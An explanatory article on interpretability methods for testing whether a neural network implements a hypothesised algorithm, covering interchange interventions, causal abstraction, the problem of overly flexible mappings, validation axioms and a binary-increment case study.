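An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis by patching activations and checking whether the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed these interventions as part of a theory called causal abstraction, which the Stanford AI Lab explains with a network that adds three numbers.

The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third. On 1, 3, 5, the sum S is 4 and the answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, S is 9 and the answer is 15. If we replace S in the first calculation with its value from the second, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. An experimenter who thinks a certain hidden unit holds S can make the same replacement in that unit and check whether the network outputs 14.

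| What the unit contributes | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The first number only | 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |
| Nothing | 9 |

The patch distinguishes most of these roles, but two of them predict the same output, 12, so experimenters have to test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches that give the predicted answer. If the network and the algorithm agree on every patch of this kind, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

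More than one algorithm can score highly for the same network, as the search through small XOR networks showed. The score also depends on how the experimenter matches activity to S.

### When the mapping does the computing

Networks often represent a quantity across many neurons. Experimenters therefore transform a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between inputs, and then transform back. Distributed alignment search normally learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation.

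With no limit on the transformation, the test becomes empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect mapping then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activity in any layer;
- from every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer;
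- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The three-number example shows roughly why. Suppose the mapping turns the activity for each input into a pair consisting of the value of S and a code that identifies the input. After the swap, the pair is S = 9 with the code for "1, 3, 5". No real input produces that pair, so the mapping can send it back to any activity, including one that makes the network answer 14. The mapping has then computed 9 + 5, so the swap's success is not evidence that the network ever computed S.

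Such mappings can also be learned. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the mapping to align language models with an algorithm that does the name-prediction task by tracking the order in which the names recur. They reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so did not meet the theorem's last condition.

The choice of mapping also affects conclusions about where a computation happens. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, rotations located the intermediate comparisons much better in early layers than in the third. With a flexible mapping, that difference vanished. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but an experimenter may not find it. One of the algorithms tested stayed near 50% under every mapping, which the researchers attribute to the limited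 capacity of the mapping they trained.

### Limiting the mapping

One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In the largest language model whose training Sutter and colleagues followed, rotations came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as it should in a useful test. But the restriction assumes that networks store information in linear form, which isn't always true. A stricter limit therefore makes success more informative but failure less so, because a rotation can fail either when the network doesn't use the algorithm or when it stores the intermediate values in some other form.

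Linear mappings can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues had already found a direction that controlled the answer in an MLP with random weights. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear mappings connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable in the algorithm. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping, but adding another linear step made these false connections more likely.

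Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof relies on extreme overfitting, which testing on new inputs should detect. But their mappings on random models were accurate on held-out examples, so this check did not rule them out. Running the same search on an untrained network is a better control. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

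Philosophers have long discussed the similar problem that, under a loose enough description, almost any physical system carries out any computation. They had expected stricter causal requirements to solve it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind because it applies to a definition that already includes interventions.

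Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for a network to use an algorithm. They ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without anyone having to state that algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the activity of one network's variants is more similar to that network's activity than to the other's. A score near 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the two networks.

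One task had six hand-written algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. The score averaged 0.43 among different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method can detect broad differences in networks whose algorithms are known. But in ordinary models, earlier ablations determine which components the method may alter, so a backup component that they missed could affect the result.

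### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both judge a hypothesis by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also compare the intermediate steps. They require one function that translates activity into the algorithm's symbols and another that translates symbols back into activity. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms, each with an error rate of at most ε:

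| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's translated activity after each step, and the algorithm's value when it runs from the start |
| Component equivalence | The same activity, and the algorithm's value when it runs only the latest step from the network's own previous state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer before and after the algorithm takes over all steps up to a given point |
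| Component replaceability | The network's answer before and after the algorithm takes over a single step |

The prefix axioms matter because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step looks accurate, but the ten steps together may be wrong on 10% of them.

For the modular-addition network, Nanda and colleagues had evidence similar to what the component axioms require, but none for the prefix axioms. Palumbo and colleagues tested the three steps of the proposed algorithm, which passed all four axioms. The test found no mismatches, which corresponds to an upper limit of ε = 0.000335. This shows that the proposed steps still work when they run one after another, which the ablations had not shown.

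That success depended on a loose definition of a match for the waves in a + b that the second step produces. Palumbo and colleagues treated two sets of values as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, so the algorithm's values and the network's essentially never matched. All ten values, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, presumably have to agree at once, so this test is demanding. Still, it reveals a mismatch in the middle of the computation that deleting frequencies from the logits could not detect. The loose definition ignores the details in which the Clock and its rivals differ, so meeting it is weak evidence that the network performs exact multiplication.

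Palumbo and colleagues' other network is a clearer example of why the steps need checking. It classifies logical formulas with five true-or-false variables by whether they can be true, and it seems to do so by trying different assignments of values to the variables. The researchers described its 34 important neurons with two sets of rules. Under the simple rules, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. Under the flexible rules, some assignments can also reduce a neuron's activity.

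| Description | Error rate for the neurons | Error rate for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Flexible rules | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple rules reproduce the network's answers better but the activity of its neurons less accurately, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have chosen the less accurate description of the mechanism. Both descriptions also required the researchers to set active neurons to an artificially high value. Without that boost, the final error rates were 13.5% and 24.9%.

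Flexible mappings are a problem for the axioms too. Suppose a network stores 1/x, and the hypothesis is that it stores x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so neither causal scrubbing nor interchange interventions detect the error. The axioms can reject the hypothesis if the translations must be linear, since no straight line fits 1/x at more than two points. They can't reject it if any translation is allowed, because a translation could then compute 1/x.

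### Checking a network against a program

In most of these studies, researchers first examined a network and then proposed a mechanism. In 2026, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, started from a program that theorists had already written for transformers. It adds 1 to a binary number, which is simpler than adding two arbitrary numbers. For each bit, the program

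1. retrieves the bit;
2. sets a carry to 1 if every bit to its right is 1, and to 0 otherwise;
3. outputs 1 if the bit and the carry differ, and 0 if they are the same.

For example, 1011 becomes 1100. The last bit always has a carry of 1, so it flips. The third and second bits flip too, because every bit to their right is 1. The first bit stays the same because the second bit is 0.

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on half of the examples, and the networks answered all the test examples correctly. They used distributed alignment search to look for each quantity along a single direction in the 16-bit networks, with chance performance at 0.5.

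| Quantity | Where it aligned best | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved bit | First attention layer | 0.98 |
| Carry | First MLP | 0.96 |
| Output bit | Second MLP | 0.97 |

These locations match the program, which uses attention to retrieve bits and MLPs for the logic. On untrained networks, the same search scored only 0.50 to 0.51, so the mapping alone did not produce the alignment. Simple classifiers could read each quantity from the activity with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activity along the classifiers' directions scored only 0.68 to 0.82. Again, being able to read information from the activity did not reliably show that the network uses it.

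During training, alignment on this test rose from near chance to above 0.95 as the networks began to generalise, first for the program's retrieved bit, then for the carry and finally for the output. Unlike excluded loss in the modular-addition network, this measure tracks particular steps of an algorithm.

The result for the carry is the most informative, because any network that answers correctly must represent the output bit somewhere near the end. Lu and colleagues also tested two programs that combined the bit and the carry with AND or OR, and these scored 0.52 and 0.54 for the output. Both give wrong answers, so the network's ordinary behaviour had already ruled them out. A harder control would be a different program that gives the right answers. For instance, a network could find the last 0 in the number, then flip that bit and every bit to its right. This flips exactly the bits whose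 carry is 1, so a direction that marks which bits to flip could be mistaken for the carry under either program.
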